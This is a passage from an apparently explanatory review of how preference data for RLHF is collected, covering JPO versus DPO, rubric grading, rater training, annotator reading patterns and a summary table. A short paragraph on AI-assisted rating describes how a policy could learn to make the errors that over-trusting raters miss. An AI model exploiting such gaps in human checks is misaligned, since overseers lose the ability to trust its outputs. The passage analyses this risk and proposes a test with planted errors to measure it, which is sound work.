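JPO is the same as DPO when both answers share a prompt, because the prompt's probability cancels. When the prompts differ, their probabilities don't cancel, so training can reduce the loss by making the winning answer's prompt more probable, which doesn't improve the answers.

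JPO beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on general requests, measured by how often ChatGPT preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. JPO had twice as much preference data in those tests. With equal amounts, its lead on summaries was 4.2 points. ChatGPT also supplied the training labels, so the results partly measure how well each method learned ChatGPT's preferences.

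A common scale still has no zero point, and it may also measure the wrong thing. ChatGPT's instructions were to judge which response better answered its own prompt, so a perfect answer to a trivial question could beat a decent answer to an urgent one, even if the second was worth far more to its user. Some pairs are hard to judge at all, such as Bansal and colleagues' example of a fried-rice recipe and an answer about stealing a neighbour's wifi, where a rater has to weigh helpfulness against harm. People agreed with each other on 62% of cross-prompt comparisons of summaries, compared with 69% of those within a prompt.

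### Grading against written criteria

With a rubric, the rater grades each sample on several points, and a fixed rule turns the grades into a preference or a reward. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies its criteria in order, and the first difference between two samples decides the preference. If the supplied documents contain the answer to a legal question, an attempt to answer beats a refusal, and two attempts are compared first on how well the documents support them, then on correctness, then on completeness. If the documents don't contain the answer, a refusal beats an attempt. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference and the rest were ties.

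Grading samples on several criteria shows why one won. If the grades are fixed and compared in a fixed order, they can't produce a preference cycle. Grading each sample separately also prevents the other sample from influencing the grade. AI raters were easier to sway with a change of style when they compared samples side by side. Grades can also be used to set a minimum standard. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) accepts a training pair only if the preferred answer meets a basic level of correctness, the rejected one has a definite flaw, and their scores differ by a set margin.

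The rule for combining grades also introduces errors. Under the legal rubric, a small difference in support from the documents outweighs any difference in completeness. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights. Samples get no credit for qualities the criteria leave out, which may be why general rubrics did poorly in the earlier test on research reports.

Grades can be coarse, too. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), people graded research questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. When a quarter of the grading was done, over 85% of the grades were 1 or 5. Such grades separate good questions from bad ones but can't rank the good ones.

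### Teaching raters to answer the assumed question

Designers usually change the preference model to fit the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and co-authors tried to make the raters fit the model. They taught people the payoffs of a delivery game and asked them to compare clips. Some groups learned to judge a clip by the reward collected in it, and others by regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available.

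Training made people's choices fit the intended standard significantly better, with ten people in each group. Rewards learned from people trained to judge by regret led to good policies more often, but those learned from people trained to judge by collected reward did so less often, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity in that kind of data. When people moved to a new game with different payoffs, training on collected reward still shifted their choices, but training on regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, so calculating regret may have tired them.

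Changing only the question takes much less work. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards collected reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change choices. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted choices towards another.

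Training may change what people want as well as how they report it. In these experiments, the researchers had fixed the payoffs and could check the learned reward against them, which nobody can do for a chatbot. If raters who value reassurance are trained to choose medical answers by accuracy alone, their choices will fit a simpler model, but the reward will omit something they cared about. Designers may want that, but then they have decided part of the reward themselves by writing the instructions. A partial check would be to let the same people later choose freely between complete conversations and see whether the learned reward predicts their choices.

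Asking people two questions may be safer than training them to answer one. In the earlier gamble, error-free comparisons of outcomes were the same whether the prize was 9 or 11. Asking whether taking the gamble was a good decision distinguishes the two cases, since the answer is no for a prize of 9 and yes for a prize of 11. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining datasets in this way.

### Help with checking a sample

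None of these questions helps if the rater has missed the relevant fact. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read by blurring the text until they moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Raters were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. They reread something in 54% of trials, and returned to the answer they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38% against 25%).

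Rereading was correlated with higher agreement between raters, and long reading times with lower agreement. Hard pairs probably cause both slow reading and disagreement, so the second correlation doesn't show that rushing raters would help. Blurring the text may also change how people read. Still, the results suggest where raters need help. A tool could point to an unread passage near the end of an answer, or run a program and show the result.

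In Xing's model of limited attention, a tool that raised attention from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the minimum number of labels by a factor of 25.

An AI assistant that flags possible errors could also make raters less careful. Suppose a rater working alone catches half of all wrong doses, and the assistant flags 40% of them, all of which the rater confirms. If the rater checks the rest as carefully as before, the pair catches 70%. If the rater comes to trust the assistant and catches only 10% of the unflagged errors, the total falls to 46%, below the 50% the rater would catch alone. The remaining errors would be the ones the assistant tends to miss, and a policy trained on these labels could learn to make them.

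A developer can measure this by planting known errors in some samples and comparing raters with and without the tool. The test should also count how often raters reject correct samples, since a tool that flags too much would make raters seem good at catching errors.

### Which question for which error?

| Error | Change to the question | Cost or new error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zero point | Acceptability label, rating or option to reject everything | Raters' standards differ | Good in theory; tested on film-review text and in simulations |
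| Forced choices between equals | Tie option | Margin depends on the tie model | Good in theory; small tests with AI labels |
| Size of the difference unknown | Strength label | Raters use the words differently | Human labels; mixed gains in accuracy |
| No common scale across prompts | Comparison of answers to different prompts | More reading and lower agreement | Moderate gains, with an AI model as both rater and judge |
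| Neighbouring sample sways the judgment | Separate grades on written criteria | Omitted criteria, arbitrary weights, coarse grades | Good for separate scoring by AI raters; weaker for rubrics |
| Rater and model use different standards | Training or new wording | Fatigue, and possibly changed preferences | Small experiments in simple games |
| Rater misses or can't see a fact | Tools, fuller access or AI help | Time, and reliance on a fallible assistant | Theory and observation of reading |
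| Near-copies split the vote | Pairs or full rankings instead of one favourite | More judgments | Strong in theory; small test with AI raters |
| Raters want different things | A stated context, where one would settle the matter | Finding the right context | Good on artificial examples; weak on real votes |
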